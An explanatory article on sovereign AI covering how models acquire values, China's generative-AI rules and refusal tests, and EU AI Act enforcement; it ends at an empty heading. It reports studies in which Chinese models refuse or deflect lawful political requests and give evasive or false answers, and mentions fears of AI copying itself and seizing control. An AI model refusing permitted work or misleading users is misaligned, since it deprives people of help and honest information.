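# Sovereign AI and National Resistance to Foreign-Defined AI Values

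## What sovereign AI means and how models acquire values

Sovereign AI is artificial intelligence that a state builds, hosts or controls to avoid depending on foreign providers. The term can cover a data centre on national soil or a national model, which is a language model that a government or domestic firm presents as the country's alternative to foreign ones. Some sponsors want a model that handles religion, history, politics and family life according to the country's own laws and customs rather than a foreign company's judgement. Others make no claim about values and would willingly run a foreign model with foreign values, as long as nobody abroad could switch it off.

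Governments have taken up the idea quickly. By January 2026 they had started nearly 130 initiatives in more than 50 countries to build AI capabilities independent of foreign control, according to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited by Lawfare. These counts reflect intentions more than working systems. Samira Gazzane finds in *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (World Economic Forum, 2026) that more than 60 countries have published an AI strategy, but only a handful have backed one with dedicated computing capacity.

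### Sovereign AI and digital sovereignty

Writers disagree about how much control sovereign AI requires. Under the strict definition in a Lawfare article, domestic actors build and run the country's models and control the data and infrastructure behind them. Almost no country meets that standard. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent.

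Most analysts therefore define the term more loosely. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) uses it for a spectrum of strategies, short of full self-sufficiency, that raise a country's capacity to make independent decisions about AI. CSET prefers the term "partial sovereignty". Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, defines it as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems and so keep control over them. He divides that capacity into eight layers, including data, models, computing power, energy, education and cybersecurity, and calls self-sufficiency across all of them a logistical impossibility for most countries. Under such loose definitions, a government that buys everything abroad could pass as sovereign if it bought deliberately. But they also allow each layer to be assessed separately, which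 matters because a country can own every machine in its data centres while a foreign company decides how the model on those machines behaves.

Digital sovereignty is the older and broader claim that a state should control the data, infrastructure and software it depends on. In the 1990s many people expected global networks to weaken the state, and in 1996 the American writer John Perry Barlow published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. *Digital sovereignty* (Pohle and Thiel, 2020) traces how governments defied that expectation. China moved first, under the names "cyber sovereignty" and "internet sovereignty", because its leaders saw networked communication as a threat to the political system. Russia and other authoritarian states later adapted the idea.

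Xi Jinping gave the best-known statement of the Chinese position at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015. In his *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015), he listed "respect for cyber sovereignty" as the first principle for governing the internet and based it on the sovereign equality of states in the United Nations Charter. He said each country had the right to choose its own path of development and model of regulation online, and no country should interfere in another's internal affairs. DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015) reported the same day that, according to rights groups, China was only trying to justify its control over what people do online. Both accounts can be right, since the rights groups were describing a motive and Xi was stating a principle. The principle is also general enough for a democracy to adopt.

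Europe adopted similar language after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, disclosed in 2013 how the United States and its allies collected communications on a vast scale. Pohle and Thiel find the reaction slightly paradoxical because governments, rather than objecting to the concentration of power itself, asked for a digital sphere of their own, with national control over communications, data and regulation. Deutsche Telekom proposed keeping intra-European internet traffic inside Europe, a plan known as Schengen routing that failed for lack of political support. France and Germany announced Gaia-X, a European cloud service, in 2019, and in July 2020 the German government promised to make digital sovereignty a "leitmotiv" of European digital policy. *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty*, a paper from the United Nations University, links the new round of debate to measures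 such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which for the first time bound actors outside EU territory, and China's Cybersecurity Law.

Claims to sovereignty over data soon extended to AI. The British investor Ian Hogarth predicted "AI nationalism" in a 2018 essay, and Belli's definition of AI sovereignty dates from a collection that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Ray (2025), in *Sovereign remedies*, quotes Michael Kratsios, who later ran science and technology policy for the Trump administration, as saying in 2024 that each country wanted some control over its own destiny on AI. Language models also raised an issue that was absent from the cloud disputes, because a cloud server stores what its customers put there, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers and somebody has shaped how it does so.

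### Supply, law and values

Three motives travel under the one phrase, and they call for different remedies.

Secure supply is the simplest of them. A government fears that a foreign company, or the government behind that company, will cut off a service its hospitals or ministries rely on. In 2026 the United States government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a June 2026 workshop held with Carnegie, the episode pointed to dangerous capabilities, but people abroad mostly talked about an American "kill switch". This worry has little to do with the content of a model's answers, and a state can respond to it by stockpiling chips, signing access agreements or keeping a second-best model in reserve.

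Legal control concerns which country's courts and regulators have final authority. The European disputes after 2013 were about legal control, as are data localization laws, which require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Governments usually justify these laws as protection against foreign intelligence agencies. Pohle and Thiel add a motive that governments rarely state: localized data is also easier for domestic police and intelligence services to reach. A foreign company can satisfy a demand for legal control without changing its model, by running the model in a local data centre and obeying local orders.

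The values motive concerns the answers a model gives. A government objects that a foreign company has decided what counts as offensive, which side of a territorial dispute is correct, or whether a model should discuss apostasy. Meeting that objection requires changing the model's behaviour or replacing the model, which a contract over servers cannot do. CSET sorts motives differently, into national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. It places values under soft power, as something the United States and China project outward and other countries respond to. That fits Singapore's effort to build models for Southeast Asian languages, but it fits less well a government whose chief concern is what its own citizens read. Especially in Germany, people also use "digital sovereignty" to mean the individual's power to decide, and an individual may want answers that the state would rather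 not allow.

Real projects mix the three. CSET describes how Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, meaning Chinese models on hardware in the buyer's country. The buyer gains legal control and some security of supply, but it still depends on Chinese technology and receives a model whose values Chinese developers shaped. It is uncertain how much governments care about who shaped the values. The experts at the Stanford and Carnegie workshop thought that emerging economies worried mainly about dependence, extraction and market concentration, and wanted cheap models that suit local languages. But those experts came from civil society, industry and universities, not from the governments whose wishes they described.

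### How a model acquires values

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of general text, which produces a base model. Nobody writes moral rules into the model at this stage, but the text is full of them, and a model trained on far more English than Tamil will have absorbed far more of what English speakers take for granted. A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that it may produce repetitive or harmful output.

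Developers then fine-tune it, which means that they train it further to change its language, knowledge or behaviour. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a paid worker, the annotator, picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a program that gives every answer a single score $r$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard assumption, which is that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

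$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

This procedure treats disagreement as noise around one correct judgement. Halpern and colleagues object that ideas of correct behaviour differ across backgrounds and cultures, so the single score is a collective decision, reached by something like a voting rule that nobody chose openly. The last training step can then enlarge a modest majority. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A on a question with only two possible answers, A and B, the formula scores A about 0.41 higher than B. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is how strongly developers push the model toward high scores. A model that started out giving each answer half the time ends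 up giving A 60 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88 percent at $\beta = 5$ and 98 percent at $\beta = 10$. If the 40 percent who preferred B all came from one country, the model would give their answer only 2 percent of the time at $\beta = 10$. Annotators are also seldom a sample of the people who will use the model. Conitzer and colleagues list where developers have recruited them, including the online labour markets Mechanical Turk and Upwork.

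A written document can do part of this work. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how a model should behave. Some of its rules may be red lines, which no user, customer or government can change. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's early version of the method, researchers wrote a list of principles. A model repeatedly drew a principle from the list and revised its own answer to fit, and the revised answers became training material. Then a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its judgments replaced an annotator's in training the reward model. People can inspect the principles, but somebody still chose them, and the Anthropic researchers admitted that they had done so "in a fairly ad-hoc way". Principles also conflict, for instance when respect for a user's faith is at odds with frank medical advice, and someone or something has to decide which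 takes priority.

The last layer lies outside the model. A company that offers the model as a service can add standing instructions to every conversation and run separate programs that scan questions and answers and block some of them. It can change this layer in an afternoon, without retraining the model. When the model refuses to answer or help, the user usually cannot tell whether the refusal comes from the training or from a filter.

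### What a state can change

The easiest way for a government to influence AI is to regulate the running service. It can license chatbots, fine their operators, require them to block listed topics, or shut them out of the national network. This requires jurisdiction over the company or the connection, but no technical skill in AI. These measures don't change the model itself, and they are hard to enforce on a copy that someone runs on a private machine.

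A government cannot directly change a foreign company's behaviour specification, but a government with a large enough market can bargain for localization, which means adapting a global model to one country's language, law or norms. The company decides how much to adapt the model, and its red lines still apply.

A state that has a model's parameters can fine-tune the model itself. Several developers publish their parameters, so a ministry or national firm can take one of these open models, hire its own annotators, write its own principles and train the model accordingly, at a small fraction of the cost of starting from scratch. But by CSET's count, nine of the top ten open models by quality were Chinese, so a country that does this to escape American values may well start from a Chinese base model. Whether fine-tuning replaces the base model's tendencies or only masks them has to be measured.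 Researchers use the term cultural alignment for how closely a model's answers match the values of a given population on a stated test.

Training a base model domestically gives a state some control over the text on which the rest of the model's development builds. It is also by far the most expensive option, and a small language may not have enough text for a training run, in which case developers make up the shortage with foreign material.

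### One specification for every country

All of these levers push models toward separate national versions. Some AI safety proposals would instead move them toward an aggregated specification, a single document that combines the preferences of many people or states under a stated rule.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot show a powerful system to be safe, since testers may miss failures. It proposes three components instead. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification as far as the world model is accurate. This looks achievable for narrow machines, such as DNA synthesizers that provably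 cannot make certain pathogens, an example the paper gives. It is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because people disagree about what counts as harm and because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world. The paper ranks specifications from 0 to 7. Level 2 is a text in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets, which is roughly what today's behaviour specifications are. Level 7 would encode everything that people might want, in all contexts.

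The proposal does not call for one text for the whole world, and it anticipates that specifications will vary with the use. It says the criteria of acceptable risk "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation" but leaves open how. One candidate, from Conitzer and colleagues, is social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It offers methods for deciding whose views to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. Conitzer and colleagues expect a principled procedure to be fairer and to bring "broader buy-in", and they warn that improvised ones could create a basis for conflict between groups. The buy-in is a prediction in a position paper, and neither team has tested it on governments.

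Proving that an AI system complies with a set of rules does not show whether anyone accepts them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their certificates to the inspections that made nuclear treaties possible, which let each party check the others with little trust. But the parties had negotiated those treaties beforehand, and a state that disliked the terms could decline to sign. An aggregated specification would be calculated, and it would govern the answers given even in countries whose preferences had been outweighed. Each country's influence would also depend on the method, since counting people would give India and China far more weight than Estonia, while counting states would give all three the same weight. A government that holds to the principle Xi set out in Wuzhen would object to any method, because it claims the right to choose its own rules even when everyone else has voted fairly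 for different ones.

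## China's political requirements for public AI services

China was among the first countries to regulate the content of AI answers by law. On 10 July 2023, seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures took effect on 15 August, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. They apply to the running service, while a national standard that took effect in November 2025 also covers the text a model learns from and the workers who correct its answers.

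### What the Interim Measures require

Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation held by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires everyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". These are twelve values that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including prosperity, democracy, equality, patriotism and friendliness. It would be hard to test a chatbot against them, but the article also lists prohibited content, including incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information. It also prohibits content that harms the nation's image, a much broader category that can include accurate criticism. The remaining requirements would be familiar to European and American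 regulators. Providers must prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and make answers more accurate.

The measures bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so a chatbot operator cannot argue, as a social network can, that a user wrote it. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithm. Where existing laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

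Companies, universities and research institutes that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt from the measures. A bank can run an unfiltered model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train any model it keeps in-house. The measures therefore regulate influence over the public rather than a model's capabilities. Article 20 lets the regulator ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before Article 20 took effect, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026).

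### Filing before release

Article 17 also requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. The phrase is older than the measures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, traces the same criterion through the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic voices and images. Generative AI thus came under a system that regulators had built for news feeds and short videos.

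A company offering a public AI service in China needs a full national filing if it develops a model, fine-tunes someone else's, or runs its own copy. An application that calls a model already on file only has to be registered with the local office. Sabio describes this division in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies written for a firm that sells help with entering the Chinese market. Under these rules, a Chinese firm can't avoid the full filing by downloading an American open model and adapting it.

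The register held 302 services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. These figures should not be read as the number of models or firms, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). According to the same report, China had more than 700 million generative AI users by the end of June 2026, more than half the population. Each service already online must show users the name of the model behind it and its filing or registration number.

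Pan and Xu describe the "filing" of models as government approval before release. They quote a Carnegie Endowment finding that the regulator's own teams audited models with "a strong focus" on how they answered politically sensitive questions. Approval has become quicker. Officials in Beijing put the average time at two months, and companies there had filed 216 models by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

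Supervision continues after a service is released. During a campaign between April and July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. In the first phase of a larger campaign in 2026, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

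### The national standard

The Interim Measures do not specify when a provider has done enough to comply. The numerical requirements come from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard issued in April 2025 and in effect since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies are not legally bound to follow. But its drafters meant it to support filing, testing and evaluation, and regulators and outside testers use it as a reference, so ignoring it would be risky for a company.

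AI companies helped write the document. CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek among the drafting organizations, along with several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The list doesn't show who wrote which clause. CSET's translators say it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given how hard its AI companies compete and how often they replace their models.

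Everything in the standard depends on a list of 31 risks in its Appendix A.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to the national image, separatism, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
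| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine and finance | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, unhelpful content |

The first group repeats the political list in the Interim Measures almost word for word and ends with an open-ended category, "Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The other 23 risks would be largely uncontroversial in most countries.

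#### Training data

A provider must sample every data source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning that it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the provider must not use that source. A source can be a whole website, a data supplier or an open dataset, so the rule can also exclude acceptable content. For example, if one in fifteen of a foreign newspaper's articles covered Chinese dissidents in terms that a checker judged harmful to the national image, the provider could not use any of the newspaper's articles, even those on unrelated subjects such as sports. Providers may still use foreign data in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data. CSET's translators note that "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

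The provider then filters the remaining data. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96 percent must be clean, and in an automated check of at least a tenth of all the data, 98 percent must be clean. The people who label data for safety must first pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, so the state's list of risks guides their judgement. A human must review every item of safety data.

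#### Testing the answers

To test the finished model, the provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others, and the provider must update it monthly. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the answers by hand. They also run an automated check on a sample of at least the same size. In each check, 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

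Suppose reviewers put 1,000 questions to a chatbot and find 73 answers with at least one risk:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1000 - 73}{1000} = 92.7\%$$

The chatbot passes. With 100 bad answers it would still pass, at exactly 90 percent, and with 101 it would fail.

The calculation pools all the risks, including the eight political ones. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 50 for each political risk, those eight account for 400 questions, or a fifth. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 200 of them. A model could give forbidden answers to half of those 200 and still reach 90 percent if all its other answers were acceptable. Regulators are unlikely to let such a model through, and a separate test on refusals makes it harder for one to get that far. Still, a score of 90 percent is by itself a weak guarantee of political compliance.

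#### Refusing and answering

The drafters anticipated that a model could do very well on the first test by refusing every question, since a refusal contains nothing forbidden. They therefore require the model to answer all questions except those that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, which it must refuse.

The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks, and at least 500 that it should not refuse. The second set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95% of those drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second.

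The model must answer questions on these subjects, though a cautious company would find it safest to refuse. Its answers must also avoid the 31 risks, and the simplest way to meet both demands is to train the model to give an approved account. A specialized model may leave some of these subjects out, but then it has to refuse questions about them. A legal assistant that doesn't cover history, for example, would have to decline a harmless question about the Tang dynasty.

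The provider also maintains a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates it weekly. It must warn users that repeated illegal input can lead to suspension. For models that run on a phone, where a government usually has least control, the standard requires a keyword filter on the device, stored safety logs, and updates whenever the phone goes online.

### What Chinese models refuse

Two studies published in 2026 measured how models from Chinese developers behave on political subjects. Neither isolates the effect of the rules, but together they narrow down what it could be.

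Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models, from OpenAI or Meta's Llama family, refused 0 to 2.8 percent of the time.

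Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the foreign models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were no worse than their American counterparts. Some errors were evasions. When asked about internet censorship, one model left out the blocking system and said that the government manages the internet according to law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That error may be censorship, or the model may have made up an answer because its training data contained almost nothing about him. Censoring the training data would make such fabrications more likely.

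Pan and Xu tested some other explanations for why Chinese models refuse more often than foreign ones. Refusals fell when they asked in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This suggests that Chinese-language training text alone does not explain the gap. The gap was also far smaller on 30 less sensitive topics where official accounts are public, which is evidence against the explanation that Chinese developers are simply more cautious or less skilled.

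ChatGLM, the one Chinese model whose tested version predated the Interim Measures, refused least. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, which could explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu state that their study is observational and does not prove causation. DeepSeek is the only Chinese model they tested from 2025, and the others date from 2023, so the results mostly describe an early period. Their refusal rates come from queries through programming interfaces and don't capture some behavior in consumer products. In manual tests of those products, they found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

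*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests more precisely what triggers a refusal. It covers ten models: four American, four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) and two smaller open ones, Llama and an older Qwen. It uses 72 political requests written in the voice of an ordinary citizen planning something lawful and peaceful, such as a petition. Each request has three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, which differ only in the names of the cities and the government, making 216 prompts. The table gives the percentage of the English requests that each group of models refused.

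| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Two smaller open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

General caution can't explain the first row, because the Chinese models received the same request each time. Asked to help with a petition in a Canadian city, Kimi offered a practical plan. When the researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels. The second row makes this result harder to interpret, because American models, which no Chinese regulator had approved, also refused far more often when a request concerned China. They may have learned that organizing a petition in China can put the organizer in danger, but the experiment can't show that.

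Liu and colleagues also compared requests to express an opinion with requests to organize people. Research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could mobilize people. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern, refusing 32.6 percent of requests to express an opinion and 59.7 percent of requests to organize, averaged over the three settings. Even for activities that supported the government, refusals rose from 23.6 to 53.7 percent when the request involved mobilizing people.

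The models, however, did not separate criticism from mobilization as well as the censors had. They refused 42 percent of requests that only criticized the government. But when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, the three models that completed the task correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilizing 95 percent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify some of the requests, all of them about organizing in China.

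That 42 percent is hard to reconcile with the standard's rule that a model must answer every question that isn't clearly extreme. One reason may be that providers write their own test questions, so a model can meet the 5 percent limit without being tested on a request to draft a complaint about a city government. Liability probably matters as well. A company risks punishment as the producer of any forbidden answer its model gives, whereas an excessive refusal usually just annoys a user. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation along with two others, spillover from ordinary safety training and the makeup of the training data, and say their experiment cannot distinguish among the three.

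Comparisons between countries are much less reliable than comparisons within one model. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues used 58 politically harmful requests, such as rigging an election or censoring the press, and 58 harmful but non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests. With four models on each side, there are 70 ways to assign the country labels, and about a quarter of them would produce a difference at least as large ($p = 0.243$). Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models, changed the 18.4 points to $-0.9$. Any claim that Chinese models refuse more political requests than American ones therefore depends on which American models are tested. Pan and Xu's foreign group consisted of OpenAI and Llama models, which rarely refuse. Adding a more cautious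 model might have narrowed their gap too, though probably not on questions about Chinese dissidents.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models refused outright less often on Chinese subjects, and the gap between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank by about 42 points. But 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese deflected the request, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. An auditor who counts only refusals would miss most of these deflections, and the standard's own refusal test probably would too. Companies have good reason to prefer deflection, since a polite redirection doesn't look like a refusal to testers or users.

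Some of the state's influence reaches models without an order from any regulator. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, reports that commercial models answer questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu write that decades of censorship have removed accounts of protests from the Chinese internet, so there is less to censor in a model trained on it. A foreign developer that trains on Chinese text inherits the same gaps, even if it never files anything with Chinese regulators.

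### AI that imitates people

In July 2026, China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services came into force, extending its rules from what a model outputs to how it interacts with users. 解 and colleagues think the measures largely complete the framework begun in 2022. The draft that the regulator released for comment in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. It would have required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

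Worry about emotional dependence on chatbots is also common outside China, and a government could adopt a rule like the two-hour reminder without sharing China's political aims. The national standard already contained a milder rule that guardians must be able to limit children's time on a service. It is too early to judge the new measures by their effects. Of the 133 services that completed national filing in September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China listed only one as a human-like service.

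### Weapons and loss of control

The list of 31 risks that testers check includes neither weapons of mass destruction nor an AI system that escapes human control. Testers would have to classify instructions for making a nerve agent as promotion of terrorism, a threat to national security or a danger to someone's health. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee behind the national standard published in September 2024 and China updated a year later, covers both dangers more directly. The framework warns that AI could sharply reduce the expertise a person needs to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that future systems might acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try to take control from humans.

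Governments elsewhere largely share these worries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models lists both dangers, and leading American developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons. China has repeated the concerns in its proposals for global AI governance. But the framework is guidance and sets no pass rate comparable to the 90 percent for chatbot answers. The filing system applies only to services for the public, so a laboratory model that could design a pathogen or copy itself to another computer would need no filing until someone offered it to the public.

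## Europe's AI law and its publicly funded models

The European Union has no list of opinions that a chatbot must hold or avoid. Its main AI law, the AI Act, regulates how people use AI and how companies develop it, but mostly lets developers decide how their models answer political questions. Europe's publicly funded model projects emphasize languages, open data and lawful training. The clearest written account of national values comes from Switzerland, which is not an EU member.

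### Fundamental rights in a product law

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Under Article 1, its purpose is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a bill of rights that begins with human dignity. The Act's legal basis is the EU's treaty power to harmonize rules for products sold across its single market, so it treats AI systems much as EU law treats lifts or toys. Anyone who sells an AI system in the EU must meet the rules, wherever they are based.

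EU legislators expressed their values mainly by deciding what AI systems may not do. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists practices banned since February 2025, including manipulative or deceptive techniques, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material started to apply on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

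The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and migration, have not yet taken effect. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Before using these systems, some organizations will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, is still collecting comments on a template for that assessment.

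Some of the Act's language resembles China's. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the risks of the largest models. The word "false" is as open to abuse here as in China's Interim Measures. But in Europe providers assess the risk themselves, and no official samples a chatbot's political answers before its release.

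### Duties of model providers

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many applications. Since August 2025 their providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Providers of such models must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

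Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these providers' models, restrict the models' access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its first formal step, in late August, was to request information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed training summaries. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

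The Commission has few people to enforce the AI Act. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, asking how many had happened, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk summarizes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

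### Who signed the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, meant for the most advanced models, lists four dangers that providers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

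Most of the large American developers signed the EU's AI Code of Practice. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, along with Mistral and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the Code creates legal uncertainty and includes measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright provisions an over-reach and other parts harmful to innovation.

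Signing the EU's code of practice for AI developers is weak evidence that a company agrees with it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Google signed while warning that the rules could slow AI in Europe. Still, the companies' public objections concerned copyright, paperwork and legal certainty. Neither Meta nor xAI complained that Europe was imposing its morals, and xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks.

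### Italy's order against DeepSeek

European authorities can also block a foreign model under older laws. In late January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became a worldwide success, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply "completely insufficient" and on 30 January ordered the company to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

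The Garante's order against DeepSeek rested on the General Data Protection Regulation, which also binds companies outside the EU. Journalists were reporting at the time that DeepSeek's chatbot avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but the company could have met the Garante's demands without changing any of the chatbot's answers. The authority had treated an American company similarly in 2023, when it restricted ChatGPT for about a month until OpenAI gave users more information and control over their data.

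The order did not stop people in Italy from downloading DeepSeek's open models and running them on private machines. Running them this way sends no data to China, but the models still respond as their developers trained them to.

### Mistral, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM

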